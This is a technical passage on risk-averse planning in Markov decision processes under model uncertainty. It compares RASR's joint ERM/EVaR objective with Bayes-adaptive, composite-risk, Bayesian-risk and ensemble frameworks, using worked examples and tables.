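In the last row of the table, the fixed-model value is only 0.69 above the value for a planner who knows that the success probability is 0.5. In a long undiscounted run, the better model contributes almost nothing to the expectation inside the logarithm, so the bad model's probability affects the value only by adding a constant, −log(0.5)/α = 0.69. If that probability were 1%, the constant would be 4.6, and the value of 100 steps would be 42.6. At a constant α, planning with the joint objective thus becomes nearly as cautious as robust planning for the worst model. This tendency does not appear under resampling, and discounting limits it by bounding the return.

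A fixed model can also make a plan safer than the mean model suggests. Suppose the second step pays 1 when the attempt fails. A low success probability then lowers the expected reward in the first step and raises it in the second. The ERM of the two steps is 0.831 with a fixed model and 0.795 under resampling. Planting two crops that need opposite weather reduces risk in the same way, and planning with the mean model would undervalue the combination.

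### Where the mean-model argument fails

Taken literally, the infinite-horizon assumption of Hau and colleagues describes a fixed model, which their mean-model proof doesn't cover. The proof assumes that the next state has the same value whichever model produced it, but in the ten-step example the remaining nine steps are worth 7.57 if the success probability is 0.9 and 3.42 if it is 0.5. The mean model would give a value of 5.84 for a plan that is worth 4.48.

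Even a planner with no aversion to risk can go wrong this way. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, the process starts in a state that pays 1 per step and stays there with an unknown probability X, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One can think of a machine that earns 1 a day until it breaks down. For a known X, the expected return is 1/(1−γX). Averaging over X gives

−log(1−γ)/γ,

which is 2.56 at γ = 0.9. In the mean model, the machine survives each day with probability 1/2, and the expected return is 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82.

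With a fixed X, a machine that has lasted a month is probably a good one, but the mean model treats it as no more reliable than a new one. A new machine's chance of surviving its first two days is 1/3, compared with 1/4 under the mean model, and the ratio between the two probabilities grows over longer periods. In the earlier example with repeated attempts, the expected return was right only because the outcome of one attempt didn't affect whether there would be another.

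### Putting the posterior into the state

A fixed model does not rule out dynamic programming for ERM. The planner needs a larger state that includes what he currently believes. Let b be the current posterior and p̄_b the mean model under it. When action a in state s leads to s′, Bayes' rule turns b into a new posterior b′. The equation is

v_t(s, b) = max over a of ERM^(αγ^t)[ r(s, a) + γ v_(t+1)(S′, b′) ],

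where S′ follows p̄_b.

This recursion is exact. After any history, p̄_b gives the correct probabilities for the next state, and multiplying them along a run gives the correct probability of that run, so the return has the right distribution. The return's ERM satisfies the same equation as before because the pair (s, b) follows known transition probabilities. This enlarged problem is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

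In the two-step example, a success raises the probability of the better model from 0.5 to 0.64, and one more attempt is then worth 0.651. A failure lowers that probability to 0.17, and one more attempt is then worth 0.443. At the start, the planner therefore faces a value of 1.651 with probability 0.7 and 0.443 with probability 0.3. The ERM of these two amounts is 1.118, the correct value for the fixed model.

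The search over risk levels for EVaR also carries over to the enlarged problem, because it only swaps two maximizations.

#### Policies that depend on history

Now give the planner a choice at each of three steps. He can make an attempt, or he can take a certain 0.45 and learn nothing. The posterior after each set of results determines what a last attempt is worth:

| Results so far | Probability of the better model | Value of one more attempt |
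|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.584 |
| One success | 0.64 | 0.651 |
| Two successes | 0.76 | 0.712 |
| One failure | 0.17 | 0.443 |
| One success and one failure | 0.26 | 0.483 |
| Two failures | 0.04 | 0.394 |

The best plan is to make two attempts, then take the 0.45 if both failed and make a third attempt otherwise. This plan has an ERM of 1.633. A planner who uses the mean model makes all three attempts, because he always values an attempt at 0.584. He believes his plan is worth 1.753, but its true value is 1.609.

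The best action at the last step depends on both earlier results. If the second attempt failed, the planner should try again if the first succeeded and stop if both failed. A policy that uses only the time step and the current state can't make this distinction. RASR's result that a deterministic Markov policy is optimal therefore relies on resampling, which makes past results uninformative. The optimal policy is still Markov in the enlarged state, but it depends on history when expressed in terms of the original state.

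Information now has value because what the planner learns from one attempt can change the next decision. After one failure, with two steps left, a single attempt is worth 0.443, less than the certain 0.45. The planner should still make the attempt, because if it succeeds he will want to attempt again at the last step, and this possibility raises the value of the two steps from 0.900 to 0.904. Under resampling there is nothing to learn, so no one would accept a worse gamble in order to learn from it.

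#### Growth of the enlarged state

The posterior depends on the history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. With 10 states and 4 actions, there can be over 100 million histories after five steps. Different histories sometimes lead to the same posterior. In the example with repeated attempts, only the number of successes matters, so n attempts can produce only n + 1 posteriors. A Dirichlet posterior also depends only on how often each transition has occurred, but a full MDP has a separate count for every transition, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

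For infinite horizons, RASR's algorithm switches after some step T′ to a risk-neutral plan, which is easy to compute for the mean model. The switch is still justified in the enlarged problem because the risk level still approaches 0. However, the risk-neutral plan must now also account for learning, so finding it is no longer an ordinary MDP problem.

Some methods avoid the large state by changing the objective. For example, *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR over the posterior at each Bellman step.

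### CVaR in Bayes-adaptive MDPs

Rigter and colleagues maximize the CVaR of the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, where the model stays fixed throughout a run. Their objective covers both risks because the return varies with both the model and the random outcomes. Their work appeared more than a year before the RASR preprint, so Hau and colleagues were wrong to say that earlier research had treated the two risks only in isolation.

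They interpret the objective as a contest with an adversary who can make bad models more likely, and bad transitions more likely within each model. For any model and any run, the product of the factors by which the adversary changes these probabilities may not exceed 1/(1−β). In the ten-step example at β = 0.9, the limit is 10. The adversary can double the probability of the model with success probability 0.5, which makes that model certain. The remaining factor of 5 lets the adversary concentrate on the worst fifth of runs in that model, which average 2.81 successes. This average is the CVaR of the return when the model is fixed. If the model were resampled, the CVaR would be 4.40, so the choice between fixing and resampling the model affects CVaR as well as ERM.

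#### The search method

This objective is hard to optimize because the enlarged state includes the whole history and the adversary can choose from a continuous range of changes to the probabilities. Rigter and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. At each of the adversary's turns, they use Bayesian optimization to propose changes that are likely to hurt the planner. The planner searches again after every real step. The method has to recompute the posterior throughout the search tree, which makes complicated priors impractical.

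In the search, the planner can see how much of the adversary's budget remains. Rigter and colleagues adapted this from Chow and colleagues' method of tracking the risk level, and state that solving the resulting game maximizes CVaR. Hau, Delage and colleagues later showed that tracking the risk level can overstate the best CVaR. Their counterexamples apply here too, because an MDP with known probabilities is a Bayes-adaptive MDP with one candidate model. Solving the game is therefore not guaranteed to maximize CVaR. The counterexamples don't invalidate the experimental scores, which come from simulated returns.

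#### Tests with a fixed model

Unlike in the RASR experiments, Rigter and colleagues kept the model fixed within each run of their tests. They drew a true model from the prior, ran the planner on it, and repeated this 2,000 times. One of the competing planners applied Chow and colleagues' CVaR method to the mean model. RASR also replaces the uncertain model with its mean, but it uses EVaR instead of CVaR.

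In the betting game, a player starts with 10 and has six chances to bet up to 10. The prior gives an average win probability of 10/11 but allows for a much worse game. In the driving problem, a car crosses a road network with uncertain travel times for each type of road. The table shows each planner's CVaR at a given level when the planner is set to that level, except for the risk-neutral planner, which has no level to set.

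| Planner | Betting, β = 0.97 | Betting, β = 0.8 | Driving, β = 0.97 | Driving, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR on the mean model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Bayes-adaptive tree search | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Bayes-adaptive value iteration | 10.00 | 20.77 | not run | not run |
| Bayes-adaptive policy gradient | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| Risk-neutral Bayes-adaptive search | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

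At β = 0.97, the mean-model planner lost everything in the worst 3% of betting games. Rigter and colleagues explain that it underestimates the chance of losing repeatedly. The probability of losing the first two bets is (1/11)², or 0.8%, under the mean model, but 5% under the prior, because a first loss makes a bad game much more likely. Two bets of 5 are enough to lose the whole stake, so a planner concerned with the worst 3% of games would disregard two early losses under the mean model but not under the prior. Tree search and value iteration both scored about 10 at this level and had an average return of 10, which is what a player gets by never betting.

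At β = 0.8, the betting scores of the mean-model planner and the tree search are within sampling error (about 1) of each other. In the driving problem, their scores differ by over 7. The risk-neutral planner, which learns as it drives, scored slightly better there than the mean-model planner, which doesn't. Not learning during a run can evidently worsen the score as much as ignoring risk does.

Tree search took 18 seconds per betting game at β = 0.97, and value iteration took about 2.4 hours to compute its plan. Rigter and colleagues did not run value iteration on the driving problem because it scales poorly. Policy gradient did slightly better than tree search in one column but was unreliable elsewhere, and it took over ten hours to train for the driving problem.

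### Which risk measures allow a Bellman equation over states

Since the enlarged state grows so quickly, it would help to find a risk measure that works with the original states alone. Benyamine and colleagues proved that there are almost none when the planner averages over outcomes. The value of a policy from state s is then

V(s) = ψ[ E[R^π | P] ],

where the run starts in s and ψ acts on the uncertainty about the model. An ordinary Bellman equation would require

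V(s) = ψ[ E[ r(s, A, S′) + γV(S′) | P ] ],

where A is the policy's action. Benyamine and colleagues ask for which ψ this holds in every discounted MDP of a certain class. The class is deliberately favourable. The uncertainty about different states is independent, and the set of possible models has no gaps.

Suppose ψ is law invariant, monotone and not constant. With a fixed model, the equation holds only if ψ is the worst case or the best case. With a resampled model, ψ can also be the expectation. The answer is the same whether the equation must hold for every stationary policy or only for the optimal values, which Benyamine and colleagues found surprising.

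#### How the proof works

The main step uses a small MDP without any choices. From the start, the run goes left with an unknown probability Z and right otherwise. The expected return from the left state is X and from the right state Y, and both are also unknown. All three are independent. The Bellman equation then requires

ψ[ γ(ZX + (1−Z)Y) ] = ψ[ γ(Zψ[X] + (1−Z)ψ[Y]) ].

The proof also shows that ψ leaves constants unchanged. Setting Z = 1 then gives ψ[γX] = γψ[X], which leads to positive homogeneity and rules out ERM at any finite level other than 0. With Z = 1/2, the value of a sum of independent quantities must equal the sum of their values. This rules out both CVaR and EVaR. For example, the farming company's 100 independent fields had a total EVaR of 897, while 100 times the EVaR of one field is 115.

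Mu and colleagues (2024) showed that a monotone measure with this additivity is a weighted average of ERMs at different levels, including negative ones. Because scaling the return rescales ERM's level, positive homogeneity requires the weights to stay the same when all the levels are multiplied by the same positive number. The weights can therefore fall only on levels that this scaling doesn't change, which are 0, plus infinity and minus infinity. At these levels, ERM is the expectation, the worst case and the best case, respectively.

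The last step is to exclude mixtures of these three. With Y = 0, the equation implies ψ[ZX] = ψ[Z] · ψ[X] when X is never negative. Suppose ψ gives equal weight to the worst case and the expectation, and let X and Z be uniform between 0 and 1. Then ψ[X] and ψ[Z] are both 0.25, so their product is 0.0625. But ZX has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.25, so ψ[ZX] is 0.125. Similar calculations rule out every other mixture.

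A fixed model and a resampled one give the same results in the small MDP, because it visits each uncertain state only once. They differ for the machine that runs until it breaks down, because a fixed model applies the same unknown probability every day. For this machine, the expectation satisfies the Bellman equation only under resampling. The worst case satisfies it under both models, because the X that is worst for one day is worst for every other day.

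Benyamine and colleagues prove a second version that requires a form of continuity instead of monotonicity. Additivity and homogeneity make the value of X equal to the value of the average of many independent copies of X. By the law of large numbers, that average approaches the expectation of X. The expectation is therefore the only candidate, and it too is ruled out when the model is unknown but fixed.

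#### Why the theorem does not contradict RASR

The theorem is about planners that average over outcomes, whereas RASR applies ERM to the outcomes. In the small MDP, the soft-robust planner averages over left and right but applies ψ to Z. This mismatch, which RASR avoids, produces the equation that most measures do not satisfy.

The theorem considers only values that depend on the state alone, so it doesn't apply to RASR, whose values also depend on the time step. Benyamine and colleagues mention adding the time step as a way to solve ERM and EVaR problems when the model is known. The theorem also doesn't rule out the recursion that includes the posterior. It does explain why a soft-robust planner can't solve the fixed-model problem by choosing a different law-invariant measure.

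In the three-step example with a fixed model, no recursion based only on time and state can find the optimal policy for the joint objective, because the best last action differs between histories with the same time step and the same latest result.

### How hard the fixed-model problem is

Benyamine and colleagues collect the known results for planners who average over outcomes. In the table, "polynomial" means polynomial for a fixed discount factor and, in the worst and best cases, for a convex and rectangular set of models.

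| Measure over models | Fixed: Bellman equation over states | Fixed: difficulty | Resampled: Bellman equation over states | Resampled: difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case or best case | yes | polynomial | yes | polynomial |
| Expectation | no | NP-hard | yes | polynomial |
| VaR | no | NP-hard | no | NP-hard |

They attribute the result for the expectation to Le Tallec (2007), who proved that maximizing the average return is NP-hard even with two equally likely fixed models. Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch (2019) show the same for discounted returns over an infinite horizon, and Steimle and colleagues (2021) studied the finite-horizon problem. The result for VaR comes from Delage and Mannor and applies to general distributions over models.

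These results also limit how efficiently a fixed-model version of RASR can be solved. At α = 0 the joint ERM objective is the expectation, so an algorithm that solved the problem efficiently at every risk level would also solve Le Tallec's problem efficiently. Exact solution is no easier at very small positive α, because ERM then differs from the expectation by at most αw²/8, where w is the width of the range of returns. The same holds for EVaR, which equals the expectation at β = 0.

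NP-hardness concerns exact solutions in the worst case. With two candidate models, the posterior is a single number between 0 and 1, and the planner's values change gradually with it. A fine grid over that number should therefore give a good approximate plan, at least when αw is moderate. With 100 sampled models, as in Lobo and colleagues' version of the population problem, the posterior has 99 free numbers, and a grid would have too many points to be practical.

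## Frameworks that weigh the two risks differently

RASR applies the same risk level to random outcomes and to model error, which is why its two ERMs merge into one. For a single attempt, RASR therefore ranks a known 70% chance of success and an unknown chance that averages 70% as equally good. Many people would rather have the known chance, and several frameworks let a planner act on that preference by treating the two risks differently.

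### Known and unknown odds

Expected utility theory supports RASR's indifference. Both attempts fail 30% of the time, so someone who cares only about results has no reason to prefer the one whose chance of failure is known.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person wins a prize by drawing a ball of a given colour. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour wins. No single pair of probabilities for red and black can explain this, because both would need to be below one half in the second urn. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

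Raiffa replied in the same year that a coin toss removes the ambiguity. Someone who tosses a coin to choose the colour wins from the second urn with probability one half, whatever the urn contains. But the coin toss only helps when two offsetting bets are available, and a farmer who doubts his pesticide usually can't bet that it will fail.

A planner also has a practical reason to treat unknown odds as worse. The average of 0.7 may come mostly from the prior, and a planner who distrusts that prior may want a plan that depends on it less.

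A planner can dislike unknown odds without being ambiguity averse. When the model stays fixed over several attempts, its errors repeat, and the joint ERM already penalizes this repetition using a single risk level. Ambiguity aversion is an additional dislike of unknown odds that applies even to a single attempt.

### Separate risk levels

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, rank choices by

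E[ φ( E[u(X) | P] ) ].

The utility function u describes the planner's attitude to known odds. The increasing function φ acts on the expected utility in each model. If φ is linear, the two expectations merge into ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, the planner also dislikes differences in expected utility between models.

Choosing u(x) = −exp(−αx) and φ(y) = −(−y)^(κ/α) gives the same ranking as two nested ERMs, with level α for outcomes and κ for models:

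ERM^κ[ ERM^α[X | P] ] = −(1/κ) log E[ ( E[exp(−αX) | P] )^(κ/α) ].

Here φ is concave when κ is at least α, and a straight line when they are equal.

Suppose an attempt pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, and its success probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. At α = 5, its ERM is 0.45 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. The table shows how the attempt's value depends on the two risk levels, where a level of 0 means taking the expectation.

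| Level for models (κ) | Level for outcomes (α) | Success probability 0.9 or 0.5 | Success probability known to be 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

Most of the drop in value in this example comes from penalizing random outcomes. Penalizing only model risk lowers the value from 0.70 to 0.61, while penalizing only random outcomes lowers it to 0.29. Penalizing both at level 5 gives 0.24.

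A planner who is averse only to random outcomes prefers the unknown odds, valuing them at 0.29 and the known odds at 0.24. Averaging over models is therefore not neutral toward ambiguity when the planner is averse to random outcomes. ERM falls as its level rises, so the value is at least the joint ERM when κ is below α and at most the joint ERM when κ is above α. The planner is indifferent between known and unknown odds only when κ equals α.

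Unequal levels also break the reduction to the mean model. If κ = 2α, the formula becomes

−(1/(2α)) log( m² + s² ),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation, across models, of E[exp(−αX) | P]. At α = 5, the attempt with unknown odds has m = 0.305 and s = 0.199, so its value is 0.20. If the success probability is known to be 0.7, m is the same but s is 0, and the value is 0.24. The mean model determines m but not s, so the planner can't average the posterior and then discard it.

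When the risk levels α and κ differ, problems with several steps have the same difficulty as the soft-robust objective, because solving backwards from the last step generally gives a different value from ERM^κ[ERM^α[R | P]]. A framework that weighs the two risks differently must therefore either apply both measures at every step, which changes the objective, or keep one objective for the whole run, usually without a Bellman equation.

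### Both measures at every step

Ma, Chen and Xu (2024), in *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, apply both measures at every step. Written for rewards, their Bellman equation is

v_t(s, b) = max over a of ψ_M[ ψ_O[ r + γ v_(t+1)(S′, b′) | P ] ].

Here b is the current posterior over models. The planner applies the outcome measure ψ_O to the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state under each model P, then applies the model measure ψ_M to the results, weighting the models by b. Bayes' rule updates b to b′ after each observation, so the chosen action depends on both the state and b.

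Several older frameworks are special cases:

| Measure over models | Measure over outcomes | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| none, the model is known | any | risk-averse MDP, step by step |
| worst case | expectation | robust MDP |
| expectation | expectation | Bayes-adaptive MDP |
| coherent measure | expectation | Bayesian risk MDP |

Joint ERM for a fixed model also fits this framework, although Ma and colleagues don't list it. They allow the risk measures to change over time, so a planner can use ERM at level αγ^t for both measures. By the tower property, the step-by-step value then equals the ERM of the total return.

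For most other pairs of measures, the value calculated step by step for the start doesn't describe the risk of the whole run. Suppose a planner makes two attempts under one fixed model, whose success probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. He uses CVaR at β = 0.5 over models and the expectation over outcomes. The two models give expected totals of 1.8 and 1.0 successes, so the CVaR of the expected total is 1.0. The step-by-step calculation gives 1.06 because it overvalues the second attempt under the worse model. The first attempt still succeeds half the time under that model, and after a success the planner thinks the better model is more likely and values the second attempt at 0.61 instead of 0.5.

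Ma and colleagues mention that a planner could instead apply one risk measure to the joint distribution of models and outcomes, and that the result may differ. RASR also uses a single measure but applies it to the total return.

#### What the composite approach guarantees

Working backwards finds the best policy for the step-by-step objective when the horizon is finite, and value iteration converges to the unique solution when the horizon is infinite and costs are bounded. Ma and colleagues also prove that, as the posterior concentrates on the true model, the values and policies approach those of a planner who knows the model and applies ψ_O at every step, so only caution about outcomes remains in the limit.

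For several choices of ψ_M, such as the expectation and VaR, the error in the value after t observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. Ma and colleagues also claim a rate of 1/t under what they call mild conditions, but their proof requires the value's slope with respect to the unknown parameter to be zero at the parameter's true value. An attempt that earns 1 with probability θ has an expected payoff of θ, which has a slope of 1, so even this simple case gets only the slower rate.

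Their result that deterministic policies suffice also depends on how they score randomized choices. They score a coin toss between two actions by averaging the actions' risk values, so a toss can never beat the better action. If they included the toss in the expectation within each model, a planner who looks at the worst model could prefer to randomize, like the robust planner choosing between two actions with opposite payoffs.

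#### Computing and testing it

Handling the belief takes the most computation. Ma and colleagues describe each posterior by a few numbers, such as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and build a grid of representative posteriors. At each step, they extend the grid with the posteriors that new observations could produce, merge those that are close together, and restore any that merging left too far from the grid. The bound on the distance between the true posterior and the grid grows in proportion to the number of steps.

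The choice of risk measures also affects how hard the problem is to solve. Using VaR over models gives an optimization problem with a binary variable for each sampled model, which is hard to solve at scale. Using CVaR for both risks gives a convex problem under the paper's assumptions about costs and transitions.

Ma and colleagues tested their planner on a bettor who repeatedly stakes part of his wealth on an event of unknown but constant probability. The bettor starts with a flat prior and pays commission on his winnings. They compared their planner with others, including a risk-averse one that uses the most likely probability and a robust one that plans for the worst plausible probability. They report that theirs was more robust and had less variable results than both, especially when there was little data. In a second test, on inventory, its values and policies approached the true optimum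 as data accumulated. They did not compare it with RASR, so these tests don't show whether separate measures do better than a joint one.

### Bayesian risk MDPs and learning online

A Bayesian risk MDP is averse to model error and neutral to random outcomes, like the soft-robust methods, but it applies its risk measure at every step. Lin and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for finite horizons, with the posterior as part of the state. Later versions for infinite horizons keep the posterior fixed while computing a plan. Their Bellman equation is

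v(s) = max over a of ψ_M[ E[r + γ v(S′) | P] ],

where each step uses an independent draw of P from the posterior. The state does not include the belief, so the problem stays small and has an optimal stationary deterministic policy. The planner can still learn by acting for a while, updating the posterior and solving the equation again. He doesn't anticipate this learning, so the equation gives no credit to an action for the information it would provide.

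*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* derives how much such a planner underestimates a policy's value when ψ_M is CVaR. With many observations, the planner's estimate is approximately normally distributed around a point below the true value. The gap between that point and the true value shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, and grows with the confidence level β.

For one attempt with a true success probability of 0.7, the planner's value at β = 0.9 is about 1.75 posterior standard deviations below the posterior mean. This puts it at about 0.62 after 100 observations and 0.69 after 10,000. An unusually lucky record can still make the value too high, about 4% of the time in this example. Unlike RASR, the Bayesian risk planner responds to the amount of evidence but ends up neutral to random outcomes.

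Pessimism about unfamiliar actions can also stop a planner from learning. The 2025 paper therefore gives methods that draw models at random from the posterior. It proves that regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of interactions. Song and colleagues object that its regret analysis relies on an exploration bonus that is largest at the start, when caution matters most.

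Their own method replaces CVaR with a quantile that changes over time. It starts with a low quantile, so the planner is cautious at first, then gradually raises it, especially for actions the planner has rarely tried. Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.70 and an unfamiliar one has an estimated value of 0.65, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.10. Under a normal approximation, the unfamiliar action's 10% quantile is 0.52, so a planner using that level avoids it. Its 90% quantile is 0.78, so a planner using that level would try it.

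Song and colleagues prove that the Bayesian regret, which averages over the possible true models, grows roughly as √T over T interactions. The average loss per interaction therefore falls by a factor of about 10 with 100 times as many interactions. This guarantee applies to learning the policy with the best average return, and it doesn't limit the chance of a very bad run under that policy.

#### Tying caution to the entropy of the belief

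Ganguly and Křetínský use a Wasserstein radius that shrinks as the entropy of the planner's belief falls. Unlike the online methods above, their method updates that belief inside the Bellman equation. They prove that the planner's value is at least what always using the largest radius would give, and at most the average of what he could earn in each possible environment if he knew which one he was in.

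These bounds can be far apart. In the bridge example, when benign and adverse conditions are equally likely, the upper bound is 89.5, the average of 99 for sprinting and 80 for crawling. The lower bound and the planner's own value are both −682, because the adversary can push even a crawling planner off the bridge. Entropy measures how unsure the planner is, whether or not that uncertainty affects his reward. In a Bayesian risk MDP, by contrast, uncertainty that doesn't change the value causes no pessimism.

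The value approaches the best possible value only if the planner keeps taking actions that distinguish the environments. Crawling has the same result under both conditions, so a planner who always crawls never learns which condition holds.

### One measure over models for the whole run

Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, give up the Bellman equation. They keep one model for the whole run and solve

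min over π of ψ_M[ F(λ, P) ],

where ψ_M is a coherent measure for losses. The occupancy measure λ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state under model P. The loss F can be any convex function of λ. If it is linear, F is an ordinary expected total cost. A nonlinear loss could charge a self-driving car for its travel time and add a penalty that rises steeply with its expected time on dangerous roads.

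They improve a policy by repeating these steps:

1. Draw a number of models from the posterior.
2. Compute the current policy's loss in each model, and how small changes to the policy would affect it.
3. Give more weight to the models with high losses. For CVaR at β = 0.9, the worst tenth of the models get ten times their usual weight and the others get none.
4. Change the policy slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted average loss.

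Wang and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks as T^(−1/2) + r^(−1/2), where T is the number of policy changes and r is the number of samples used to estimate each one. Halving the bound takes four times as many of both. The proof guarantees only that the policy approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, so a very different policy may still be better. They also extend the method to repeated episodes, with new data and an updated posterior each time, and prove that the optimal policies for the updated problems converge to a globally optimal policy for the true model.

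This framework suits a model that is unknown but fixed, because one model governs all of F. But its policies are stationary, so they can't adapt to information about the model gained during a run.

The convexity condition also rules out the ERM and CVaR of the return as losses, even in a one-step problem, although Wang and colleagues describe their method as handling both risks. The condition requires that the loss from a coin toss between two policies be no more than the average of their losses. If one policy earns 3 for certain and the other earns 5 for certain, a coin toss between them has a CVaR of 3 at β = 0.5, which is worse than the average of their CVaRs, 4. ERM violates the condition in the same way.

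### Ensembles for large problems

A planner can't store a posterior for every state and action when the states are camera images or the positions of a robot's joints. A common substitute is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately on the same data or on different samples of it. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce, so their disagreement is a rough measure of model uncertainty.

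In *SENTINEL*, Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2022) train an ensemble of networks with distributional reinforcement learning, so that each network learns the whole distribution of the return instead of only its average. They apply one risk measure to each network's distribution and a second to the results across networks. Their algorithm also adjusts each network's weight. They report that it estimated return distributions better and scored higher on risk-sensitive objectives than earlier distributional and risk-averse methods.

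Each network models the whole return, so this nesting is closer to the two-level objective ψ_M[ψ_O[R | P]] than the step-by-step methods are. But choosing the action with the best composite risk in each state may not give the best composite risk over the whole run, because most such measures lack the tower property.

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) uses a single risk measure for both risks. Its algorithm, 1R2R, learns offline from a fixed set of recorded transitions. It trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state and reward, then uses the ensemble to simulate runs. At each simulated step, it draws several possible next states from the ensemble and makes those with low estimated values more likely. A standard reinforcement learning method then trains the policy on these pessimistic runs.

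In offline learning, a policy can exploit errors in the model by choosing actions that the data don't cover. Earlier risk-averse methods used a separate mechanism to prevent this. 1R2R uses risk aversion to guard against both model error and random outcomes. Its networks' predictions differ for unfamiliar actions, which spreads out the possible next states and makes those actions look risky. Rigter and colleagues tested it on standard deterministic robot-control tasks and on problems with random outcomes, including simulated currency exchange and HIV treatment. They report strong results on the deterministic tasks and better risk-averse performance than existing methods on the random ones.

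1R2R is the closest to RASR of the other methods here. It draws a network at random and then draws a next state from that network, which is the same as drawing from the average of the networks. So, like RASR, it plans with a mean model and doesn't distinguish between random outcomes and model error. If one network predicts a guaranteed value of 10 for an action and another predicts a guaranteed 0, 1R2R treats that action like one for which both networks predict 10 or 0 with equal odds. Unlike RASR, it applies its risk measure at every step, so it doesn't optimize the risk of the total return.

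### Choosing between the frameworks

| Framework | What it measures | Model and beliefs | Computation | Risk settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | one measure of the total return | resampled, no learning | polynomial time | one level |
| Ma and colleagues | models over outcomes, at every step | fixed, updated at every step | dynamic programming on a belief grid | two measures and their levels |
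| *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* | CVaR over models of the average, at every step | resampled, updated between plans | Bellman equation over states | one level |
| Song and colleagues | quantile over models of the average, at every step | resampled, updated between plans | Bellman equation over states | a schedule of levels |
| Ganguly and Křetínský | worst case near the mean model, at every step | fixed, updated at every step | linear programs on a belief grid | a sensitivity and a distance between states |
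| Wang and colleagues | models over a loss, once per run | fixed, updated between episodes | policy gradient | a measure, its level and a loss function |
| SENTINEL | networks over returns | ensemble, retrained as data arrive | neural networks | two measures and their levels |
| 1R2R | one measure of pooled predictions, at every step | resampled from the ensemble, no new data | neural networks | one measure and its level |

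RASR's objective is the easiest to interpret because, if its assumptions hold, you can simulate many runs of a policy and compute the ERM or EVaR of the returns. Values from the step-by-step frameworks can't usually be checked this way. In the example with two attempts, the step-by-step value is 1.06, while the CVaR of the two models' expected totals is 1.0.

RASR is also among the easiest to solve, but mainly because it assumes the model is resampled. Bayesian risk MDPs make the same assumption and need only one Bellman equation, while optimizing EVaR requires ERM solutions at many risk levels. The composite approach takes more computation mostly because it tracks beliefs, which RASR would also have to do if its model were fixed.

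Separate risk levels for outcomes and models can represent more preferences, but the planner must choose a second number. He could choose it by comparing known and unknown odds. Suppose his level for outcomes is 5, and an attempt to earn 1 has a success probability of either 0.9 or 0.5, with both equally likely. He is asked what known chance of earning 1 would be as good as this attempt. If he answers 0.6, his level for models is about 16. If he answers 0.7, the two levels are equal, and RASR's single level describes his preferences correctly.
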